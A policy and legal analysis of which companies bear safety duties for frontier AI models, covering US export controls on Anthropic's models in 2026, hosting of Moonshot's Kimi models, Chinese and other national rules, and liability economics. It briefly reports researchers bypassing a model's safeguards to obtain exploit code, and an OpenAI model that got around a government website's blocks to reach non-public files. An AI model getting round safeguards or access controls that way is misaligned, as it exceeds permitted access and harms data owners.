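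Under the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan, the order takes effect immediately and the courts review it afterwards. Requiring the government to win in court first would protect companies from arbitrary officials, and Anthropic has reason to want that protection. But the requirement seems hard to justify when a danger is imminent.

Anthropic's draft is an even less formal proposal than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. After criticism of the draft, Cimino conceded that its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

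## US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026: whoever controls the release

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are only a proposal, but in June 2026 the US government took two frontier models out of use under existing export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. These rules place the main duties on whoever controls the sending, whether or not that person made the item.

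### From a voluntary framework to an order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency would identify by their cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

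The section on frontier models also said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told the law firm's clients that developers would keep control over when they released their models. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export control.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

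On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in NewsTimes, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

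Lutnick had used an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip and chip-making equipment sales to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

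Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about those services, but knows of no precedent for using the second ground to impose a worldwide restriction.

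### How Anthropic got the models back

On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the restrictions. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

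Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says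 blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time.

The department therefore restored access by withdrawing the licence requirement, not by granting a licence. Anthropic's commitments resemble the continuing duties of a company authorised to sell a drug, but they come from a letter to Anthropic alone. Its competitors don't have the same duties, and it is unclear whether a company that bought the models would take on these duties.

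### The exporter and the licence holder

US export regulations define the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority, as a principal party to the transaction, to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". According to AESDirect, an archived government site for export filings, the principal parties are generally the seller and the buyer.

Someone other than the seller can be the exporter. CustomsMobile explains that if a foreign buyer arranges for an American agent to collect and ship a machine, the agent can be the exporter.

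In the earlier example, B would be the exporter if it decided to send the model abroad, even though its subsidiary A trained it. If F later bought the model and offered it to foreign customers, F would be the exporter. D would be the exporter of its own version, however little computing power it added. The exporter is closer to the role of model provider than the duty-holder in any of the AI laws is, because being the exporter depends on who controls the release, not on who did the training.

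The exporter must also be the licence holder. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, makes the holder responsible for the proper use of the licence in its rule *Issuance of licenses*. The holder must comply with all conditions except those directed at somebody else, and must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. If B's licence required host C to block certain customers, B would have to tell C in writing, and C would then be responsible for blocking them.

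A holder that sells its product can transfer the export licence with it only if BIS approves in writing, according to the bureau's *Transfers of licenses for exports*. The new holder must be subject to US jurisdiction and take over all the responsibilities under the licence. This is stricter than the US rule for selling an approved drug.

But an exporter's duties are narrow, because export law deals mainly with who receives an item and what they may do with it. It doesn't generally require B to test a model for dangerous abilities or publish a safety framework, although a licence could include such conditions.

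### Foreigners inside the United States

Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa generally is.

The rule makes sense for an engineer who can copy a model's weights, because the weights are the technology. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rule could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order covered all of Anthropic's foreign staff until the letter of 26 June.

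It is much less clear that the rule covers people who only use the model. Suppose a doctor on a work visa at hospital E types a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model's technology stretches the term considerably. BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't enough. The deemed export rule also covers source code but not the compiled version that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source from it.

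The government could reply that access would give away some of the technology, because a foreign company could distil the model. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer can itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter covered every use of the two models, including harmless ones.

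In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. This is the strongest evidence against the government, because the bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such use. The department's authority therefore looks fairly strong over the weights and weak over ordinary use of a chatbot.

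Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court is less likely to settle the question.

If the department is right about the weights, export law can apply before a model's release. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of an unreleased model could require a licence, whereas a provider's duties under the EU AI Act may not begin until the model is on the market. But the licence would control only who has access to the model and would not restrict what the company's American staff do with it.

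### The cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable, but the June letter went only to Anthropic. When a French company uses Fable through Amazon, either Anthropic or Amazon could plausibly be called the exporter, assuming that remote access counts as an export, because each has some control over the sending. Anthropic decides whether Amazon may offer the model, and Amazon runs the service and has the contract with the customer.

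An is-informed letter imposes the licence requirement on the company that receives it. A cloud host without a letter could argue that it didn't need a licence, although export rules also forbid helping another company to break them. Nobody had to resolve this in June because the models became unavailable through the cloud hosts too. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and said it would restore access through the three cloud hosts as quickly as possible.

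The order worked because Anthropic could withdraw the models from its hosts. If B had sold C a copy of the weights with no right to take it back, a letter to B might not have stopped C from serving foreign customers. The department would then have had to write to C as well.

This would be a major change for cloud companies. Mayer Brown notes that they have relied on 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS opinions that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on the bureau's website. Under the letter's reasoning, any company that sells AI through the cloud could need a licence to serve foreign customers.

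R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port where officials can inspect a shipment. This is a good objection to controlling software that people can copy, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the computers that run it, and Anthropic shut off access within hours.

### A request to OpenAI

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. One source said officials were concerned because the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

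OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to this because it was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, but that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further.

On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a general release by OpenAI, and the release took place the next day. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary in the weeks before the release, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) suggests that the talks affected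 more than the release date.

Like the order to Anthropic, the request went to the company that could delay the release. But neither the order nor the request would have helped much with a model that its developer never planned to release, such as OpenAI's internal research model in the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had good reason to agree to the government's request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration now effectively decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although Congress has never passed a law giving it that power. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it.

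The think tank worries that a president could use this power to reward friends and punish enemies. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court for designating it a supply-chain risk.

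Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the framework sound less voluntary when he testified to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said companies now knew that if they didn't follow the path in the executive order, the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review before the Anthropic letter, and said none was required.

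The case for such a power is that a dangerous model can do harm long before Congress passes a law or an agency finishes a public consultation. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. Rozenshtein summarises this account, in which the order was a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

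Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. It says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. It also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the government kept Fable from its users for 18 days over an ability that was already widely available. But officials who have to decide quickly can't always wait for complete evidence.

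Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the executive may need to restrict a model temporarily, provided that it must disclose its actions and courts can review them.

Urgency can justify a first order without a hearing, but it is a poor reason to withhold the detailed evidence from the company or leave it guessing what would get the order lifted. A statute could allow the first order and still require reasons, a time limit and quick court review.

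Export law also addresses only part of the danger. The order applied to foreigners, but an American criminal could have misused Fable just as easily. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving every American user, and those users could still have exploited the weakness that worried the government.

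## Open-weight models and service rules: whoever offers the model to users

The Commerce Department could take Fable out of use within hours because Anthropic was an American company that controlled its own weights. A company abroad that publishes its model's weights no longer controls them, and a regulator may be unable to enforce a law that binds whoever trained the model. Regulators can more easily reach the American or European cloud companies that sell access to it. China's generative AI rules target companies that offer a model to the public, whether or not they trained it.

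### Kimi K3.1 Pro on American clouds

Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.5 was the base for Cursor's Composer 2, announced a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest open-weight model in the world once the weights were published.

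Microsoft began selling access to the model on 5 November through Foundry, its platform for AI models (Microsoft, 2026). A few days later it added a second, slightly cheaper route. According to Microsoft (2026), Fireworks AI supplies the computing infrastructure for this second route, and Microsoft handles "enterprise deployment and governance".

It isn't obvious which of these companies offers the model. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the previous version, *FW-Kimi-K3*, lists Moonshot as the author and Fireworks as the publisher. It also calls the Fireworks service "a Non-Microsoft Product", although customers find and deploy it on Microsoft's platform.

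Many other companies sell access to Kimi models. More than ten offered K3 by late August, according to Wallstreetcn's article on Moonshot's business abroad, *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Some, such as Together AI and DigitalOcean, run the weights on their own infrastructure, while resellers only pass their customers' requests to whoever runs the model. Amazon added K3 to its Bedrock service on 21 September and pays Moonshot a share of the revenue based on usage, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026).

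Anyone can download Moonshot AI's K3, but Amazon pays for it because of the licence. The licence lets anybody use, modify and sell K3, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using it commercially if the company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months. The blog Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their K3 revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

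The public licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't require anyone to test the model for dangerous abilities. Moonshot also disclaims all liability for what the model does.

### What testing the hosts do

Microsoft tests some open-weight models more thoroughly than others. *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says that models provided directly from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, go through safety and risk assessments under an internal standard. Customers who choose a model through Fireworks get tools to assess the risks themselves. K3.1 Pro seems to be available both ways, so Microsoft may have assessed it for Azure's direct customers but left Fireworks customers to do their own assessment.

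Microsoft may have assessed K3.1 Pro, but it didn't publish any results with the launch. It advised developers to try the model on typical tasks and compare quality and cost. Such tests help developers choose a product, but they won't show whether the model can help with a cyberattack. Microsoft's *Kimi K2.6*, the entry for an earlier Kimi model, describes filters that block harmful content by default. Under "safety evaluations", it states only that the provider, meaning Moonshot, hasn't supplied the information.

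Amazon relies on its customers in a similar way. AWS advises companies that use publicly available models to check the output for bias and monitor the results, and it offers optional safeguards that they can adapt. Amazon also adds such models quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced six in one day, all from Chinese companies.

DigitalOcean did test K3 before offering it, but against Moonshot's own benchmarks, in order to confirm that the model ran properly on its machines.

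On 23 July two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI, published a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber capabilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, which measures whether a model can develop a complete attack from a known vulnerability. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

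That result was reassuring about K3, but it doesn't cover K3.1 Pro, which came out three months later and is reportedly better at software-security work. No law required anyone to repeat the test before American companies began selling the new model.

### Why a duty on the trainer may reach nobody

SB 53 applies to whoever trained a frontier model, and its definition isn't limited to American companies. If Moonshot used enough computing power, it would formally have duties in California. A host that has never trained a frontier model would have no duties under the law, but a host that has trained one might have to publish a transparency report on Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, as a lab might for a model it had bought. It would be odd if a host's duties for a Chinese model depended on whether the host had trained a frontier model of its own.

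California could fine Moonshot, but collecting the money would be difficult if the company has no assets in the United States, since courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties. Revenue sharing helps a little, because American courts could in principle order American hosts to pay California the money they owe Moonshot. This wouldn't work against a developer that gave its weights away for free.

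The emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act would have a similar weakness. They would probably bind a large host that has a contract with Moonshot, but perhaps not a host below the $20 million threshold that had downloaded the weights without a contract.

The federal government could also impose sanctions. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be on the agenda for companies that did this, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Sanctions could stop American hosts from paying Moonshot, and the larger hosts would have no right to sell the model without an agreement with Moonshot. But sanctions would not remove copies that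 people have already downloaded or require anyone to test the model.

The EU partly solves this problem by treating a company that brings a model into the EU as its provider if the original developer has clearly excluded that market. Moonshot's licence for K3 contains no such exclusion, so Moonshot would normally remain the provider there.

### China: the provider of the service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They bind the *provider*, which they define as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide a service. The definition explicitly includes a company that offers the service through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

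A company can be a provider in this sense without having trained a model. If A, in the earlier example, publishes its weights abroad and C downloads them and runs a public chatbot in Shanghai, C is the provider. Hospital E isn't a provider if it uses the model only internally, because the measures cover only services for the public in mainland China.

The provider is responsible for the content the model produces, as if the provider were its publisher. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. If a customer uses the service for something illegal, the provider must warn the customer or restrict or end the service. A host can do all of this, including the further training if it has the weights, though it may train the model badly if it doesn't know how A trained the original.

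#### Filing and registration

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a safety assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The filing works much like an approval, because the provincial and national offices examine the application and the company is expected to wait for the result before launching.

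A technical document from February 2024, which a later national standard builds on, sets out the assessment in detail. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Without the 5 percent limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

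A company that builds a product directly on a model that has already been filed can use a lighter procedure called *registration*. It registers with the local office of the CAC and shows users the model's name and filing number. If the company trains the model further, it generally needs its own filing. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted filings for 302 services and registered another 105 products.

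This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, because the company that offers the model pays for most of the testing and many small firms can then rely on the result. It also treats modifiers more strictly than the EU's one-third rule. D would probably have to file its own version before offering it to the Chinese public, however little computing power it had used to modify the model.

The arrangement also works when the trainer is abroad. Under the 2024 document, companies that build on someone else's foundation model were to use one that had been through the filing process, so a host couldn't download an unfiled foreign model and offer it. A district internet regulator in Chongqing didn't need OpenAI's cooperation in 2024 when it acted against a local company that had offered ChatGPT to the public without an assessment or a filing.

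#### The technical supporter

Slightly older rules on *deep synthesis*, in force since January 2023, cover technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. They distinguish the provider of a service from its *technical supporter*, a company that supplies the technology behind it. If an app lets people create talking portraits with a model that C runs, the app company is the provider and C is the technical supporter.

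The supporter has its own duties. It must manage its training data, review its algorithms regularly and file them in much the same way as a provider. The CAC's public lists show which role each company has. If the CAC finds a serious safety risk, it can order either company to suspend the service concerned.

The 2023 deep synthesis rules and the Interim Measures can classify the same company differently. A company that sells model access only to other businesses looks like a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules. Under the Interim Measures it may also be a provider, because the definition includes APIs, but it could argue that it doesn't serve "the public". This overlap is safer than a gap, since the regulator can still contact both the seller and its business customer.

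#### Later changes and the limits of the model

China added to these rules in 2025 and 2026 without moving the main duties to the trainer. Since September 2025, service providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata, and app stores must ask whether an app generates such content. The national standard on safety assessments took effect that November. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for closer monitoring of its risks, but it does not create a new kind of duty-holder. The CAC's December 2025 draft rules on companion chatbots also placed the duties on the company providing the service.

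Other countries should be cautious about treating China's service rules as a safety regime for frontier models. The required assessment deals largely with political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, so passing it is little evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The rules also don't apply outside China, so Moonshot's filings for its Chinese services create no duties for Microsoft's customers in Ohio. It is also doubtful that publishing weights alone counts as providing a service.

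### Canada, South Korea and Australia

Canada came close to regulating hosts separately. In November 2023 the industry minister proposed amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then a bill before Parliament. For general-purpose systems such as chatbots, the amendments separated *making a system available* from *managing its operation*. Whoever first made the system available would have had to assess its risks, reduce them and test whether the measures worked. Whoever managed its operation would have had to watch for harm while people used it.

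In the example, B would have had the first set of duties, and C would have had the second if it controlled the running of the service. The division is also useful when the trainer is absent. A government paper from earlier in 2023 explained that publishing a model as open-source software would not count as making a complete system available, but offering a fully working system would. C might therefore have had both sets of duties if it had downloaded A's weights and turned them into a working service. These rules were never tested, because the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

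South Korea instead tries to hold the foreign company responsible through a domestic agent. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no address or office in the country to appoint one. A company counts as large if it had at least 1 trillion won (very roughly $700 million) in total revenue the previous year, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day over three months. The agent submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. If the agent breaks these rules, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them.

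An agent gives the ministry a contact, but the maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, around $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The user threshold also works better for companies that sell their own services than for companies that publish weights. If a million Koreans used Kimi through a Korean host, Moonshot could say that they were the host's users. But the Act also covers businesses that offer services using someone else's AI, so the host might have duties of its own.

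Australia's plan dates from 10 November 2026. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards will apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the six duties. Companies would have to:

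- keep security controls in place during development and deployment;
- manage serious risks;
- permit independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

The plan makes access to the Australian market conditional, as the law firm Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* had expected after a speech by the prime minister in July. But the government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most advanced models. The plan might therefore cover neither a cloud company that sells K3.1 Pro in Sydney, because it didn't develop the model, nor Moonshot, which did but arguably doesn't operate in Australia. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects a bill in early 2027 and notes that companies that only deploy AI are not its primary target. The bill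 could still cover developers like Moonshot by defining "operating" to include supply through a local host.

The incident that prompted the plan occurred on 18 June, when an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a government website for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. A model can do this from a computer in another country, even if its developer has no Australian customers. A rule that applies only to companies doing business in Australia would not cover that developer. The government has also accepted recommendations to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which might apply more widely.

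### What a duty on hosts could achieve

The best reason to impose legal duties on hosts is that they can act while people are using the model. A host can filter dangerous requests, close the account of a customer who keeps making them, and stop serving the model entirely. It can also report incidents that the trainer will never see. In August, Moonshot and the largest cloud companies hadn't yet agreed on what usage data Moonshot would receive.

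Hosts also matter because large models are expensive to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. China Money Network cites analysts who believe most companies would struggle to run it themselves. A rule for hosts would therefore cover most ordinary customers, even though anyone may legally download the weights.

Placing duties on hosts would not stop a determined and well-funded attacker. A foreign intelligence service can buy the necessary chips, and a criminal group may be able to rent them. The cloud company renting out the machines might not know which model was running on them, so it would be unreasonable to treat it as the model's host. Some customers would also move to hosts abroad if domestic hosts became too strict.

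These are reasons not to rely on hosts alone, but they don't justify exempting hosts, because a filter that stops unskilled attackers is useful even when skilled ones can avoid it.

The objection that hosts didn't train the model is stronger, but it applies to some duties more than others. A host with the weights can test a model's abilities about as well as any outside laboratory, but it can't document the training data or explain why the model behaves as it does. It would therefore be fair to require a host to make sure somebody competent has tested the model before it goes on sale, but not to give a full account of the training.

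More than ten hosts could each end up paying for the same tests. They could instead share one assessment, much as Chinese app companies rely on a model's filing, or a government institute could publish its own, as the British and American institutes did for K3. Larger hosts need a contract with Moonshot anyway, and Moonshot wants a share of their revenue, so these hosts could ask for test results and help with incidents in return. Small hosts that download the weights under the public licence don't have this bargaining power.

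Hosts can also end up running models they have never examined. Through Fireworks on Foundry, customers can upload their own fine-tuned versions of Kimi K2 and K2.5. If D uploaded its version of A's model to C, only D would know what it had changed, so D should be responsible for the tests. C could still monitor the service and shut it down. But close monitoring would reduce privacy, and many businesses choose a cloud service on the understanding that nobody will read their prompts. Automatic filters that alert a human only to serious misuse would reduce this problem but not remove it.

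The definition in Moonshot's licence is a usable starting point for a legal definition of a host. It covers anyone who gives third parties access to a model, or to fine-tuning of it, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes finished products with a model built into particular features, and companies that merely relay requests to a model someone else hosts. Lawmakers might want a safety law to cover relaying companies for some purposes, since a reseller may be the only one that knows who the customer is.

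## Which party should carry the duty: principles and an economic model

California's law binds whoever trained a frontier model, the EU's binds whoever releases it under their own name, and China's binds whoever offers the service. The usual reasons for such choices are a company's control over the risk, its knowledge of the risk, its benefit from the activity and its ability to pay for harm. In the example of company A's model, these reasons point to different companies:

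- Control: before release, A and its parent, B, decide how to train the model and who gets it. Afterwards, host C can shut the service down, and D can change its own version.
- Knowledge: A knows how it trained the model, D knows what it changed, and hospital E sees what happens to patients.
- Benefit: B, C and D earn money from the model, and E saves staff time.
- Ability to pay: B and C are probably large companies, while D may be a start-up with few assets.

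Control over a model and knowledge of it are good reasons to make a company prevent harm. Benefit and ability to pay are better reasons to make it compensate victims than to make it prevent harm, since a company can earn a lot from a model it cannot fix.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to choose the responsible party in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on tort theory, the theory of compensation for wrongs. The book introduced the *cheapest cost avoider*, which the Federalist Society describes as the party that can prevent or remedy a problem at the lowest cost. If that party must pay for accidents, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

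Calabresi and Hirschoff later turned the idea into a test for strict liability. Under the older Learned Hand test, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, so a court has to estimate both figures. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court only has to decide which party was in the better position to compare the two costs and act on the result. This is useful for AI because a regulator may not know how much testing is worthwhile but may know which company could find out.

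Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that D's version of the model causes an accident costing $50 million. D can cut the chance to 0.5 percent by spending $200,000 on tests and better safeguards. B would have to spend $600,000 to achieve the same reduction because it would first need to work out what D had changed. This reduction prevents an expected loss of $750,000 (1.5 percent of $50 million). Either company's precautions would therefore be worth their cost, but D is the cheapest cost avoider.

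### A company too poor to pay

Now suppose that D has only $5 million. If it is strictly liable, it will lose $5 million in an accident, not $50 million. The precautions then save D only $75,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to spend $200,000 on them. B can pay for the accident, but its precautions cost three times as much.

This is the *judgment-proof problem*, which Shavell analysed mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. He may therefore take too little care, and may also engage in an activity he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

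The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. In the example, D's precautions would be worth $100,000 to it under a negligence rule, which is still less than they cost. D would need more than $10 million in assets for the precautions to pay for themselves, compared with about $13.3 million under strict liability.

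D is also unlikely to buy full insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, covering a 2 percent chance of a $50 million loss costs $1 million a year, and nine-tenths of that premium would cover losses D could not pay itself. The law could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve safety but can also exclude companies whose activity is worthwhile. A requirement to hold $50 million in assets would shut D out even if its model were worth far more to hospitals than the risk it created.

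Compulsory insurance works best if the insurer can check what precautions the company has taken. If D could prove that it had spent $200,000 on precautions, its fair premium would fall from $1 million to $250,000, saving it $750,000. If the insurer couldn't tell, D would pay the same premium either way and have little reason to take them.

A compliance duty can avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose a regulator inspects one modifier in five each year and fines any that have skipped the precautions. A fine of just over $1 million would make the precautions cheaper for D than the expected fine, and D could afford to pay it. The fine can be far below $50 million because an inspection is ten times as likely as an accident. The regulator could also threaten to stop D from selling the model, which would be effective however poor D is.

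B could instead require the precautions in its contract with D and check that D had taken them. Making B liable would then give it a reason to get the work done at D's lower cost. As with nuclear channelling, though, this depends on a contract, and D has none with B if it simply downloaded the weights.

Even the largest AI companies could be judgment-proof in a severe enough catastrophe. If someone used a model to help start a pandemic, the harm could exceed what any developer could pay for, so a company's wealth isn't a sufficient reason to rely on lawsuits.

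### A game between two companies

The calculations so far hold one company's behaviour fixed while the other decides. But B may do less testing if it knows that D has to do some. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study this with game theory. Their game has a *generalist*, which develops a general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which adapts it for a particular use. It proceeds in four steps:

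1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The generalist chooses the performance and safety of its model and pays for them, or walks away.
3. The specialist can improve both and pays for its own additions, or walks away.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with its final performance and safety, and the companies split the revenue.

If either company walks away, both get nothing. Performance is how well the product does its job, such as summarising medical notes. Safety means investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Each company tries to maximise its share of the revenue minus its own costs, and the generalist correctly predicts how the specialist will respond. The revenue split can be fixed in advance, or the companies can bargain over it after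 they learn the rules but before they invest.

### How a weak minimum can backfire

The 2025 version of the paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also solves a simpler game in which the companies choose only safety. Suppose revenue equals the product's final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist supplies safety s and the final level is t, their profits are:

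- generalist: t/2 − s²
- specialist: t/2 − (t − s)²

With no rules, each company adds safety until the next small increase would cost more than the extra revenue it brings in. Both reach this point at 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of at least 0.4 from the specialist and nothing from the generalist. The product was already safer than that, but the generalist can now spend nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist then earns 0.2 and spends 0.16, which is still better than walking away. The generalist gets 0.2, more than it earned before. The final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

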